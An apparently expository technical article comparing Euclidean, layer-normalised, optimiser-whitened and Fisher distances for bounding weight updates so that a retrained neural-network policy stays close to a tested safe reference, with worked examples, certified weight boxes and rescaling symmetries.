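# Choosing a distance between neural-network policies for safe updates: Euclidean, layer-normalised, optimiser-whitened and Fisher metrics

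## Policies, weights and what a distance between them is for

A neural network computes its outputs using a long list of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes these until the outputs are good enough. Developers usually retrain a network after testing it and judging its behaviour safe, either on new data or for a new task. Retraining changes the weights and may produce behaviour that nobody has tested. One precaution is to limit how far the weights may move from the tested ones, which requires a rule for measuring distance. Several such rules are in use, and the same change can be tiny under one and large under another.

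### Policies and updates

In reinforcement learning (training by reward), a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Ivanov (2019), in *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, defines it as a probability distribution π(a | s) over actions a given the current state s. For a robot, the state might be a camera image and the action a motor command. A language model is also a policy under this definition. Its state is the prompt plus the text it has produced so far, and its action is the next token (a word or part of one).

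The vector θ contains all n weights of a network, and π_θ is the policy those weights produce. The reference policy, with weights θ₀, is the one developers have already judged safe. An update is the difference u = θ − θ₀ between the new weights and the reference weights.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model with about eight billion weights, on 256 additional safety examples. An automated judge then found no unsafe answers to the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a safety test set, so this model could reasonably serve as a reference policy. Next they retrained it on 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, with five passes through the data. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 0% to 85.7%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell much less, from 66.5% to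 52.5%. Across two model families, two harmless datasets and three degrees of prior safety training, the unsafe rate after 100 examples was between 59.6% and 85.7%. Training on ten safety examples was enough to bring the unsafe rate back to zero, so very little training separates a model that refuses harmful requests from one that mostly complies.

### Why limit the weights at all

Developers could instead test the retrained model again, and should do so anyway, but tests cover very little of what a deployed model will meet. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions of queries a day in deployment. If a model fails dangerously once in 100,000 queries, a test of 1,000 queries will miss the failure about 99% of the time, while a billion queries a day will produce it about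 10,000 times. Full retesting after every update may also be impractical because of the computing required, the delay, or training data that is no longer accessible, according to *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025).

Weights are easier to deal with. There are finitely many of them, and anyone with both versions of the network can subtract one from the other to get u exactly, without sampling or a judge. Some metrics then need data to estimate how much each part of u should count. The outputs of an ordinary network also vary continuously with its weights, so for any given input a small enough update leaves the output almost unchanged, but it is hard to determine how small the update must be.

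A limit on distance does not by itself guarantee safety, partly because staying close to a reference policy can preserve its faults. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues define a safe update procedure as one that works for every new dataset, including an empty one that changes nothing, so such a procedure can exist only if the starting weights already meet the safety requirement.

A small distance between two policies' weights does not guarantee that they behave similarly. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that safety behaviour depends on a few directions in weight space, so an update can stay within a distance limit and still do great damage. In their calculation for small updates, an update of fixed Euclidean length in a random direction does expected damage proportional to the average sensitivity over all n directions. If one direction carried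 all the sensitivity, an update along it would do n times as much damage as the average random update of the same length, or about eight billion times as much for the Llama model. Real networks are less extreme and real training does not move at random, so the figure only shows how loose the connection between length and damage can get. A distance limit becomes a guarantee only with a proof or a body of measurements connecting the chosen distance to the behaviour that matters.

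### A metric as a matrix

A metric is a rule that assigns a size to each update. It is usually given by an n × n matrix G, where n is the number of weights, and the squared size of an update u is uᵀGu. G should be positive-definite, meaning that every nonzero update has a positive size. If G is diagonal, the squared size is a weighted sum of the squared changes in the weights, and the i-th diagonal entry multiplies the squared change in weight i. With two weights and diagonal entries of 100 and 1, the update (1, 0) has size 10 and (0, 1) has size 1, although both have Euclidean length 1.

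Ivanov gives an example of why one might want a distance that weights parameter changes of the same size differently. Two normal distributions with means 0 and 1 are almost identical if both have variance 100, but they hardly overlap if both have variance 0.1. The Euclidean distance between their parameters is the same in both cases.

Four metrics are the main candidates for safe updates:

- Euclidean distance has the squared size Σᵢ uᵢ², the case where G is the identity matrix, and counts a change of a given amount equally in every weight.
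- Layer-normalised distance has the squared size Σₗ ‖uₗ‖² / ‖Wₗ‖², where uₗ is the change in layer l and Wₗ is that layer's reference weights, so that it measures each layer's change as a fraction of the layer's own size.
- Optimiser-whitened distance, in the version based on the common training algorithm Adam, has the squared size Σᵢ √vᵢ uᵢ², where vᵢ is Adam's running average of the squared gradient for weight i, so that moving a weight costs more where gradients have been large.
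- Fisher distance has the squared size uᵀFu, where the Fisher information matrix F is the average of ∇log π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s)ᵀ over states s and over actions a drawn from the policy itself, so that it prices a weight change by its effect on the policy's probabilities.

The layer-normalised and whitened formulas each have variants. *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (2020) presents the layer-wise idea as "deep relative trust" and combines the layers' relative changes in a product. The sum above, unlike that product, fits the matrix form. For the whitened distance, *Understanding SOAP from the Perspective of Gradient Whitening* (2025) describes Adam through the diagonal matrix whose entries are the average squared gradients. One could therefore put vᵢ itself into the formula, but the square root reproduces Adam's step, as the derivation of gradient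 descent below shows.

### KL divergence and trust regions

All four formulas start from weights. One can also compare two policies directly by their probabilities, and the standard tool for that is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a reference distribution p and a new distribution q over the same actions,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₐ p(a) ln( p(a) / q(a) ).

It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

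Say a policy facing a dangerous request has two actions, refuse and comply. The reference policy refuses with probability 0.99, the retrained one with probability 0.90. Then KL(p ‖ q) = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.90) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.10) ≈ 0.094 − 0.023 = 0.071. Swapping the two policies gives 0.144, so KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense and one has to state the direction. The same nine-point drop from a less certain starting point, 0.55 to 0.46, comes to only 0.016. (For small updates, the KL divergence is approximately half the squared Fisher distance.)

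A trust region is the set of updates whose distance from the current or reference policy stays below a limit. The name comes from optimisation, where it means the neighbourhood in which a simple approximation of the loss can be trusted. The standard examples in reinforcement learning are TRPO (2015) and PPO (2017). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that TRPO constrains each policy update by KL divergence. PPO replaces this constraint with a simpler clipped objective. Both were meant to keep training stable. Springer and colleagues observe that people working on safety often interpret such constraints as protection against harmful deviation from a safe model.

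That reading is somewhat doubtful, because the KL divergence in a trust region is normally an average over states. Suppose an update lowers the probability of refusing one dangerous kind of request from 0.99 to 0.01. The divergence on those requests is about 4.5. But if they make up one prompt in a thousand and nothing else changes, the average is 0.0045, and a trust region with a limit of 0.01 allows the update.

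### Gradient descent already contains a metric

Training itself depends on a distance, even when nobody has set a limit. Let L be the training loss, g its gradient at the current weights (the list of slopes, one per weight), and Δ a single training step. Near the current weights the loss after the step is approximately L + gᵀΔ. This straight-line approximation can be made as low as one likes by taking an enormous step, and for an enormous step it is worthless. Vastola, Gershman and Rajan (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation*, therefore add a penalty on squared length and look for the Δ that minimises

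gᵀΔ + ‖Δ‖² / (2η).

Setting the derivative to zero gives g + Δ/η = 0, hence Δ = −ηg. This is ordinary gradient descent, and the learning rate η sets how cheap movement is. Now replace ‖Δ‖² by ΔᵀGΔ. The condition becomes g + GΔ/η = 0, and the best step is

Δ = −ηG⁻¹g.

For two weights with gradient (1, 1) and η = 0.1, the Euclidean step is (−0.1, −0.1), which changes both weights equally. If G is instead diagonal with entries 100 and 1, the step is (−0.001, −0.1), which changes almost only the second weight. The unequal entries change the step's direction, whereas multiplying G by a constant would change only its length. Two developers with the same data and loss but different metrics will therefore move towards different policies.

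If G is diagonal with entries √vᵢ, the step for each weight is −ηgᵢ/√vᵢ, which is Adam's step without momentum or the small constant in the denominator. If G is the Fisher matrix, the update is a natural-gradient step.

The argument extends to measures of size that no fixed matrix G can express. According to *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026), AdamW, a variant of Adam, follows the steepest descent direction without its running averages if a step's size is measured by its largest change to any single weight. *MuonIO* (2026) derives the optimiser Muon in the same way from the spectral norm, which measures a change to a weight matrix by the most it can stretch any input vector.

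### Where a distance enters a safe-update method

Distances turn up in at least five places, and they do different work in each.

- A step limit caps the length of each training step. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) shrinks any proposed step that exceeds a Euclidean radius r. A cap measured from the current weights does not bound the total, since a thousand permitted steps in one direction add up to 1,000r.
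- A penalty adds the distance from the reference policy to the training loss. Elastic weight consolidation (2017) does this with a quadratic penalty that weighs more heavily on weights important to the old task. It discourages movement without forbidding it, and Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, point out that a strong enough reward can override it.
- Projection lets the step happen and then moves the weights to the nearest point of an allowed set. Which point is nearest generally depends on the metric. Anisimov and colleagues use a box, with a separate lower and upper bound for every weight, and there the choice happens to matter little: clipping each weight to its bounds gives the nearest point under any diagonal G.
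- The size of a certified region, a set of weight vectors proved to satisfy a stated safety requirement, also needs a measure. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for the largest such region, and they warn that it may be large only in directions that are useless for the new task.
- An alarm threshold leaves training alone and records the distance, so that developers can stop and retest when it passes a set value. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that the KL divergence from the original policy, measured on the new task's inputs, predicted how much a retrained model had forgotten, and it needs no data from earlier tasks. Their forgetting scores came from general benchmarks, so whether the same number would give warning of lost refusals is a separate matter.

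A single method can use different metrics for different purposes. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) penalises movement away from a saved checkpoint, and for small movements this penalty behaves like a squared Fisher distance with the matrix taken at the checkpoint. Its training step instead uses the Fisher matrix of the current policy. The two matrices are the same at the start but can diverge during training, so the definition of a Fisher distance is complete only if it specifies the weights at which the matrix is computed.

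## Finding the metric a method already uses

Few safe-update methods state their metric or the coordinates it requires. The metric is implicit in the method's learning rate, clipping rule or penalty. Often it is the identity matrix, which drops out of the formulas because multiplying by it changes nothing. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) traces several kinds of inconsistent results to this omission, including measurements of how flat a loss minimum is.

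### The transformation rule

Suppose a developer re-expresses the weights θ in new coordinates ψ, and let J be the matrix of derivatives ∂ψᵢ/∂θⱼ. A small update u in the old coordinates is Ju in the new ones. By the standard rule of differential geometry, which Kristiadi and colleagues apply to neural networks, G has to become J⁻ᵀGJ⁻¹, where J⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of J. The squared size then comes out the same in both coordinate systems:

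(Ju)ᵀ(J⁻ᵀGJ⁻¹)(Ju) = uᵀGu.

This works for every positive-definite G, including the identity. It fails when someone omits the identity from the formula in the old coordinates and then takes a plain sum of squares in the new ones. That sum equals uᵀJᵀJu, so the metric has unintentionally changed from I to JᵀJ.

If the software stores a single positive weight w as its logarithm, s = ln w, then J = 1/w and the Euclidean metric on w (G = 1) becomes w² in the new coordinate. Raising two such weights, 10 and 0.01, by 1% each increases both logarithms by about 0.01, so a plain sum of squares over the logarithms counts the two changes as equal. The raw weights change by 0.1 and 0.0001, and multiplying each squared change in s by w² gives approximately the squares of these amounts. Conversely, the identity metric on s corresponds to 1/w² on w, so it measures relative change, like a layer-normalised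 distance in which every weight is its own layer.

Training changes too. If the loss has slope 1 in each raw weight and η = 0.001, gradient descent on w lowers both weights by 0.001. Gradient descent on s changes w by about −ηw², which is −0.1 for the large weight and −0.0000001 for the small one. Dividing the gradient in s by the transformed metric gives a step of −η/w in s, which again lowers both weights by about 0.001.

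The agreement is approximate because the rule is exact only for infinitesimal steps. For the small weight, the step in s is −0.1, which takes w from 0.01 to 0.00905 instead of 0.009. Kristiadi and colleagues note that larger steps make the agreement worse. When measuring a finished update, converting both policies to the stated coordinates before subtracting avoids the problem.

The same paper shows the effect on a real network. It computes the Laplace marginal likelihood, a score for comparing models that combines fit to the data with the curvature of the loss. It then stores the same network as directions and lengths instead of raw weights and naively recomputes the score. The score falls from −212.7 to −227.1, although the part measuring fit stays at −143.4. The paper attributes the drop to the extra parameters in the second format and to a curvature term that is not invariant under the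 change of coordinates. A developer using this score to choose between two models could therefore pick a different one depending on how the networks were stored.

Since any metric gives consistent results if someone transforms it properly, consistency is a weak reason for choosing one metric over another. Kristiadi and colleagues say this about the Fisher metric in particular, which many people favour for its invariance. Its practical advantage is that standard differentiation software transforms it automatically, whereas with a plain sum of squares a person has to remember. (Rewriting the weights in new coordinates is also a different matter from a symmetry, which moves to other weights with the same behaviour.)

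### Auditing a training script

A reader can find the metric in an existing method by listing every operation that limits or discourages movement and checking which updates each one treats as equally large. If those updates form an ellipsoid, a matrix G describes it; if they form a box or some other shape, no single matrix can, but the rule can still be written down. The list should also record the point each operation measures from, because several common operations do not measure from the reference policy.

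| Operation | Updates it treats as equally large | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, plain gradient descent | Equal Euclidean length | Current weights |
| Learning rate, Adam | Equal Σᵢ √vᵢ Δᵢ² | Current weights |
| Separate learning rate ηₗ for each layer | Equal Σₗ ‖Δₗ‖² / ηₗ | Current weights |
| Clipping the gradient's total length | Equal Euclidean length, under plain gradient descent only | Current weights |
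| Weight decay, plain gradient descent | Final weights of equal Euclidean length | Zero |
| Early stopping | Roughly, equal size in the optimiser's metric | Weights at the start of training |
| Low-rank adapter with decay | Equal sum of squares of the two factors | Zero for both factors |
| Clipping to a box with half-widths αᵢ | Equal largest value of \|uᵢ\| / αᵢ | Centre of the box |

Gradient clipping shortens the gradient g whenever its length exceeds a set value. The step is −ηG⁻¹g, and its squared size in the metric G is η²gᵀG⁻¹g, so capping the length of g caps the step in the optimiser's own metric only if G is the identity. Under Adam, clipping may not shrink the steps at all. If it makes every gradient ten times smaller throughout training, √vᵢ also becomes ten times smaller, and the steps stay the same, apart from the effect of the small constant in Adam's denominator. Clipping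 still helps against an occasional spike, because the running average vᵢ takes time to adjust.

Weight decay shrinks every weight by the same fraction at each step, which moves the policy away from the reference even when the new data produce no gradient. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, the fraction is one in 100,000, so decay alone shrinks the weights by about 9.5% over 10,000 steps. Decaying the difference θ − θ₀ instead of θ would fix this.

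The metric implied by weight decay also depends on the optimiser. AdamW subtracts ηλwᵢ from each weight without dividing by √vᵢ. For fixed vᵢ, Adam would make the same subtraction if the loss included the penalty (λ/2) Σᵢ √vᵢ wᵢ². Weight decay is therefore a whitened penalty in AdamW but a Euclidean one in Adam.

Early stopping has an implicit metric, which for plain gradient descent is approximately Euclidean. Suppose the loss has curvature h along some direction and its minimum lies a distance d from the starting weights. After t steps with learning rate η, gradient descent has covered a fraction 1 − (1 − ηh)ᵗ of d, which is about ηth when that number is small. Training to convergence with an added penalty (λ/2)‖u‖², where u is the change in weights, covers a fraction h/(h + λ), which is about h/λ when λ is much larger than h. These approximations agree if λ = 1/(ηt), so stopping after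 100 steps at η = 0.001 is similar to using a penalty of strength 10 on Euclidean distance. For an optimiser that uses a fixed metric G, the same calculation gives a penalty on uᵀGu. The limit is soft in both cases, so a steeper loss moves the weights further in the same 100 steps.

A low-rank adapter keeps a weight matrix W fixed and learns a change ΔW = BA, where B has few columns and A has few rows. This rules out changes of higher rank, as if their size were infinite, but puts no limit on the size of low-rank changes. Weight decay on B and A penalises the sum of their squared entries, which depends on how ΔW is split between them. If B and A are single numbers, B = 2 and A = 1 give the same ΔW as B = 20 and A = 0.1, but the sums of squares are 5 and about 400. Measuring how far an adapter has moved the policy therefore requires computing the product BA first.

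A box differs most from a ball at its corners. If a model has eight billion weights and the box has a half-width of 0.001, changing one weight to its limit moves the model a Euclidean distance of 0.001, and changing every weight to its limit moves it about 89. Both updates are the same size under the clipping rule.

### Locally invariant domains

Two methods for certified regions deserve a full audit because each contains several metrics. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call their regions locally invariant domains, which are connected sets of weight vectors that contain the current weights. Every weight vector in the domain must keep the average of some badness score over the data below a threshold δ. In their experiments, the score is one minus the accuracy on an earlier task. Once developers have the region, they can run any training algorithm on any new data, as long as they then project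 the weights back into the region.

For several tasks, one can intersect the regions, since a point in the intersection satisfies every requirement. Other ways of combining regions can lose this guarantee. *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* (2026) aggregates regions from separate participants, and each combined region must be verified again because local safety does not carry over.

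Searching over all possible shapes is intractable, so the practical version uses boxes. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certify a box using interval bound propagation. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes the technique for boxes around a network's inputs, but here the box surrounds the weights. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input is 2, their product lies between 1.8 and 2.2. If the input is also uncertain, the product lies between the smallest and largest of the four products of endpoints. Intervals are summed by adding their lower endpoints and their upper endpoints, an increasing activation function maps endpoints to endpoints, and each layer passes its intervals to the next.

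At the end, every action has a lowest and a highest possible score. If the safe action's lowest score is above every other action's highest score, the policy chooses the safe action everywhere in the box. The calculation takes at most four times as much compute as running the network once.

A box that fails this test may still be safe. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) warns that interval methods can overestimate considerably because they treat parameters as independent. Ignoring the connections between intermediate values has a similar effect. Suppose a hidden value h lies between 0.8 and 1.2, the safe action scores h, and the unsafe action scores h − 0.1. The safe action always scores 0.1 higher, but interval bounds give 0.8 to 1.2 for the safe action and 0.7 to 1.1 for the unsafe one. The test fails because the safe action's lower bound of 0.8 is below the unsafe action's upper bound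 of 1.1.

The requirement concerns an average over a data distribution, but a developer has only a sample, so a statistical margin is also needed. For scores between 0 and 1, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which requires the sample average to be at least √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) below δ for a confidence of 1 − β. With 1,000 held-out examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points.

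The definition asks for the largest region according to "a specified size metric" but leaves the choice of metric open, giving the Hausdorff measure, a generalisation of volume, as an example. SafeAdapt, by Anisimov and colleagues, centres the box on the reference weights and maximises Σᵢ log αᵢ, where αᵢ is the half-width for weight i. This is equivalent to maximising the box's volume, which is the product of the full widths 2αᵢ.

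### Which steps depend on the coordinates

Multiply each weight by its own positive constant cᵢ, and have the network divide by cᵢ before using the weight. Every half-width becomes cᵢαᵢ, and the objective becomes

Σᵢ log(cᵢαᵢ) = Σᵢ log αᵢ + Σᵢ log cᵢ.

The last sum is the same for all boxes, so the best box in the new coordinates is the old best box rescaled by the cᵢ. The interval bounds are also the same, because the network recovers the raw weights before any calculation. Clipping is equivalent too, since clipping cᵢθᵢ to the rescaled bounds gives cᵢ times the clipped θᵢ.

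Other size measures lack this property. Suppose a safety requirement with two weights reduces to α₁ + 10α₂ ≤ 1. Maximising the sum of the logarithms of the half-widths gives half-widths of 0.5 and 0.05. Maximising the sum of the half-widths gives 1 and 0, which freezes the second weight. If the second weight is expressed in units a hundred times smaller, its half-width becomes α₂′ = 100α₂ and the requirement becomes α₁ + 0.1α₂′ ≤ 1. Converted back to the original units, the sum of logarithms still gives 0.5 and 0.05, but the plain sum now gives 0 and 0.1, which freezes the first weight instead.

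Only the exact optimum is guaranteed to have this invariance. Both methods search for the box with alternating gradient steps, and a gradient step on αᵢ is Euclidean in αᵢ. Rescaling a weight therefore changes the path of the search, so a search that stops early or settles in a local optimum can return a different box. Taking the steps in log αᵢ would help, because rescaling only adds a constant to log αᵢ.

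Rotating the axes, however, can change how much of the safe set a box covers. Suppose the safe updates are those with |u₁ + u₂| ≤ 0.1 and |u₁ − u₂| ≤ 1, a thin diagonal strip. The largest safe box along the original axes has half-widths of 0.05 and an area of 0.01. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, a box can fill the whole strip, with an area of 0.2. The update (0.4, −0.4) is safe and lies inside the second box, but clipping to the first box cuts it to (0.05, −0.05). Rotation preserves volume, but it changes which boxes are available and affects clipping and interval bounds, which work coordinate by coordinate. The framework also allows zonotopes, which can be tilted boxes, although its detailed algorithm and experiments use boxes aligned with the original axes.

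Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also save several boxes during a search and choose one for each proposed update. One of their rules picks the box whose nearest point has the smallest squared Euclidean distance from the proposal. Suppose the proposal is (0.3, 0.3) and two boxes are centred at the origin, A with half-widths 0.1 and 0.3, and B with half-widths 0.3 and 0.05. Clipping to A moves the first weight by 0.2 and clipping to B moves the second by 0.25, so the rule picks A. If the first weight is measured in units ten times smaller, the distances become 2 and 0.25, and the rule picks B. The change of units therefore moves the retrained policy from (0.1, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.05), in the original units.

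Rotation affects this rule indirectly. The Euclidean distance stays the same, but the boxes and the clipped points do not.

Both outcomes are certified, so the choice of units cannot make the policy unsafe here, though it can change how well the policy learns. Another rule in the same paper picks the box in which the clipped weights have the lowest loss on the current batch of data. Given the same boxes, this rule picks the same one after per-weight rescaling, because the clipped policy and its loss don't change. The experiments with language-model embeddings and CIFAR-10 images used this second rule. The experiments with handwritten digits used a strategy named "sample_largest_closest", so they may well depend on how the weights are scaled.

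### Large boxes and useful boxes

Suppose the safety requirement is a simple budget, Σᵢ sᵢαᵢ ≤ m, where sᵢ is the sensitivity of the safety score to weight i. The half-widths that maximise the logarithmic objective are then αᵢ = m/(n sᵢ), so each of the n weights uses an equal share of the budget. This gives less room to weights that affect the safety score more. A weight with no influence on the safety data gets unlimited room, so the search can keep increasing the volume by widening such weights.

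In one search that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues examined, the region was still growing after 1,000 iterations, but the regions that best allowed the network to learn a second task had appeared early on. They suspect that the search favours weights with little effect on the output and leaves the decisive ones almost frozen. They therefore save regions during the search and stop before it converges. This is sensible, but it means that size, the stated objective, no longer determines the result.

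Interval bounds distort the box further because they get looser with depth and width, and intervals in the early layers contribute disproportionately to the final uncertainty. As a rough illustration, if an early change moves each of 100 hidden values by up to r, and the next layer adds these values up with weights of ±0.1, the interval bound is 100 × 0.1 × r = 10r, whereas movements with independent random signs would typically add up to about r. After three such layers the bound is 1,000r. The search therefore keeps the early intervals narrow, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect early layers in deep networks to become effectively frozen. If the box is read as a metric, its large penalty on early-layer changes comes partly from these loose bounds, so it is a poor guide to how those changes really affect safety.

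It also limits what we can conclude about large models from the experiments. The language-model experiments certified a single linear layer on top of fixed embeddings, and the CIFAR-10 experiments certified only the final classifier. The network whose layers were all certified had two small convolutional layers and one dense layer.

An experiment on handwritten digits tested how much the shape of the region matters by freezing some of the weights before the search. With an unbiased search, accuracy on the second task was 0.20. The experiment then used a small sample of second-task data, called a look-ahead buffer, to decide which weights should stay free. Accuracy rose to 0.73 with 82.5% of the weights frozen, but fell to 0.07 or less with 95% frozen. Without look-ahead data, the best result was 0.39. Standard deviations over 15 runs were large throughout, between 0.15 and 0.25 for the best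 settings.

The experiment used two rankings of the weights, one by Fisher information and one by synaptic intelligence, which tracks how much each weight contributed to lowering the loss during training. Both reached 0.73 at 82.5%. In this experiment, the data used to compute the importance scores mattered far more than the formula. The look-ahead data did not weaken the guarantee, because every box still had to pass certification on the first task.

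### SafeAdapt and elastic weight consolidation

SafeAdapt applies the box method to reinforcement learning. Anisimov and colleagues assume someone can label every action in every state as safe or unsafe, and they call a state safety-critical if at least one of its actions is unsafe. The policy must prefer a safe action in every safety-critical state. Since the preferred action can switch abruptly, they instead optimise the total probability of the safe actions and require it to exceed M/(1 + M), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any such state.

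The threshold works because, above it, the most likely safe action has a probability greater than 1/(1 + M), while all the unsafe actions together have less. Below it, a higher total doesn't always mean a safer choice. For example, with two safe actions and one unsafe one, probabilities of 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40 give a total of 0.60 and a safe choice, while 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39 give a total of 0.61 and an unsafe choice.

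The main test was Frozen Lake, a small grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. In the second task, the holes are in different places. The researchers trained a policy on the first task and then retrained it with PPO on the second in three ways: without constraints, with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), and with clipping to the certified box. They report averages over 10 random seeds.

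| Map | Method | Old task: share of critical states with a safe choice | Old task: share of safe episodes | New task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 4×4 | Unconstrained | 0.88 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Standard 4×4 | EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Standard 4×4 | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Diagonal 4×4 | Unconstrained | 0.53 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Diagonal 4×4 | EWC | 0.67 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Diagonal 4×4 | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
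| Diagonal 6×6 | Unconstrained | 0.52 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Diagonal 6×6 | EWC | 0.74 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Diagonal 6×6 | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Diagonal 8×8 | Unconstrained | 0.49 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Diagonal 8×8 | EWC | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Diagonal 8×8 | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

SafeAdapt's safety figures follow from the proof, so the last column is the informative one. The box left enough room to learn the new task on the three smaller boards and usually on the largest. (If each run either succeeds or fails, the 8×8 figure of 0.88 cannot be an average over ten runs. Seven successes out of eight would round to 0.88, so some runs may be missing.) The certificate covers only avoiding holes, and on the standard map the retrained policy still reached the old goal in only 90% of runs.

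The guarantee needs a finite list of states and a policy that always takes its most probable action. A language model that samples its tokens meets neither condition in practice.

The experiment cannot show that a certified box is a better metric than the one in EWC, because SafeAdapt differs from EWC in two ways. EWC adds the penalty (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢuᵢ² to the training loss, where Fᵢ are the diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix. SafeAdapt replaces this weighted sum of squares with a box, and the soft penalty with a hard constraint.

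The second change matters a great deal by itself. Under EWC, a weight settles where the penalty balances the pull gᵢ of the new task, at a distance of gᵢ/(λFᵢ) from its old value. With the paper's λ = 5,000, a pull of 0.1 and a Fisher entry of 0.0001 (both my illustrative values), the weight moves by 0.2. A pull ten times as strong moves it by 2, and no value of Fᵢ sets an upper limit on the distance.

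The two methods also used different information. The EWC penalty was computed from at most 1,000 states in the original training data, while SafeAdapt's box was computed from every safety-critical state, with the unsafe actions labelled. The search for the box also used a safety threshold to set its limits, but λ was not tied to one. Anisimov and colleagues attribute EWC's failures to its soft penalty, and they may well be right, but any of these differences could have contributed.

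Two additional runs would separate the effect of the metric from that of the constraint. The first would keep SafeAdapt's half-widths but use them in a soft penalty, Σᵢ uᵢ²/αᵢ². If safety then fell to about EWC's level, most of SafeAdapt's safety advantage would be due to the hard constraint.

The second would keep EWC's metric and make it a hard limit, Σᵢ Fᵢuᵢ² ≤ r². If r is the smallest value of αᵢ√Fᵢ over all weights, every permitted update satisfies |uᵢ| ≤ r/√Fᵢ ≤ αᵢ and so stays inside the certified box. Safety would then be 1.00 by construction, leaving the reward on the new task as the result to measure. I would expect the limit to reduce that reward, because the single weight with the smallest αᵢ√Fᵢ sets r for all the others.

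## Testing a metric against rescaling and other symmetries

Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same policy, so the weights of a reference policy are partly an accident of training. Two tests show whether a metric responds to the accidental part. The first applies the same symmetry to the reference weights and the updated weights. Neither policy changes, so the measured size of the update should stay the same. The second test, which a metric can fail even if it passes the first, measures the distance between two sets of weights that produce the same policy. That distance should be zero.

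### A policy with two weights

Both problems appear in a network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, that takes action 1 with probability sigmoid(w₂ · relu(w₁)). Here relu keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns z, called the logit, into a probability.

The weights A = (1, 1) and B = (10, 0.1) both give z = 1 and a probability of 0.731. They define the same policy, but the Euclidean distance between them is √(9² + 0.9²) = 9.04.

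Adding 0.1 to w₂ at A raises the logit to 1.1 and the probability to 0.750. The same change at B raises the logit to 2 and the probability to 0.881. Both updates have a Euclidean length of 0.1, but the KL divergence from the old policy is about 85 times as large at B.

The other metrics depend on the slopes of the logit, which are w₂ for the first weight and w₁ for the second. The Fisher matrix is the outer product of these slopes multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.197. Its diagonal entries are both 0.197 at A, and are 0.00197 and 19.7 at B. For the two whitened metrics, we assume that Adam's stored average v equals this diagonal, which is roughly what Adam would store if the weights were fixed and each batch contained one action sampled from the policy.

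| Metric | Adding 0.1 to w₂: squared size at B ÷ at A | Same change of policy: squared size at B ÷ at A | Distance between A and B, metric taken at A | Metric taken at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 1 | 1/100 | 9.04 | 9.04 |
| Adam's own scaling, √v | 10 | 1/10 | 6.02 | 2.68 |
| Scaling by v | 100 | 1 | 4.01 | 4.01 |
| Layer-normalised | 100 | 1 | 9.04 | 9.04 |
| Fisher | 100 | 1 | 3.59 | 3.59 |

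The correct value in the first column of numbers is 100. The symmetry that turns A into B multiplies w₁ by 10 and divides w₂ by 10, so it turns the updated weights (1, 1.1) into (10, 0.11). An increase of 0.01 at B therefore does what an increase of 0.1 does at A, and an increase of 0.1 at B is ten times too long, or a hundred times in squared size. (The KL ratio is 85 instead of 100 because a jump in the logit from 1 to 2 is too large for the quadratic approximation.)

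The next column shows the result of the first test, which a metric passes if its entry is 1. Euclidean distance fails by a factor of 100, and Adam's own scaling fails by a factor of 10 because the square root undoes only part of the change in scale.

Every metric in the table fails the second test. The Fisher metric assigns zero length to a very short step along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, where the policy stays the same, but the straight line from A to B leaves that curve. At its midpoint, (5.5, 0.55), the probability of action 1 is 0.954. The KL divergence between A and B, by contrast, is zero.

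### Sharp and flat minima

The same problem arose in a debate about why neural networks generalise. One popular hypothesis holds that a trained network does better on new data if it sits in a flat minimum, where the loss rises slowly as the weights change. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that the usual measures of flatness depend on arbitrary scales.

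Their argument uses the rescaling that connects A and B. Multiplying the first layer of a ReLU network by α and the second by 1/α does not change the network's outputs. It divides the first layer's gradient by α and multiplies the second layer's by α, and the second derivatives within each layer change by the squares of these factors. Any minimum whose Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) is not zero therefore has an equivalent with an arbitrarily large Hessian. If the two-weight policy is trained on data in which action 1 occurs 73.1% of the time, the trace of the Hessian, a common measure of sharpness, is 0.39 at A and 19.7 at B.

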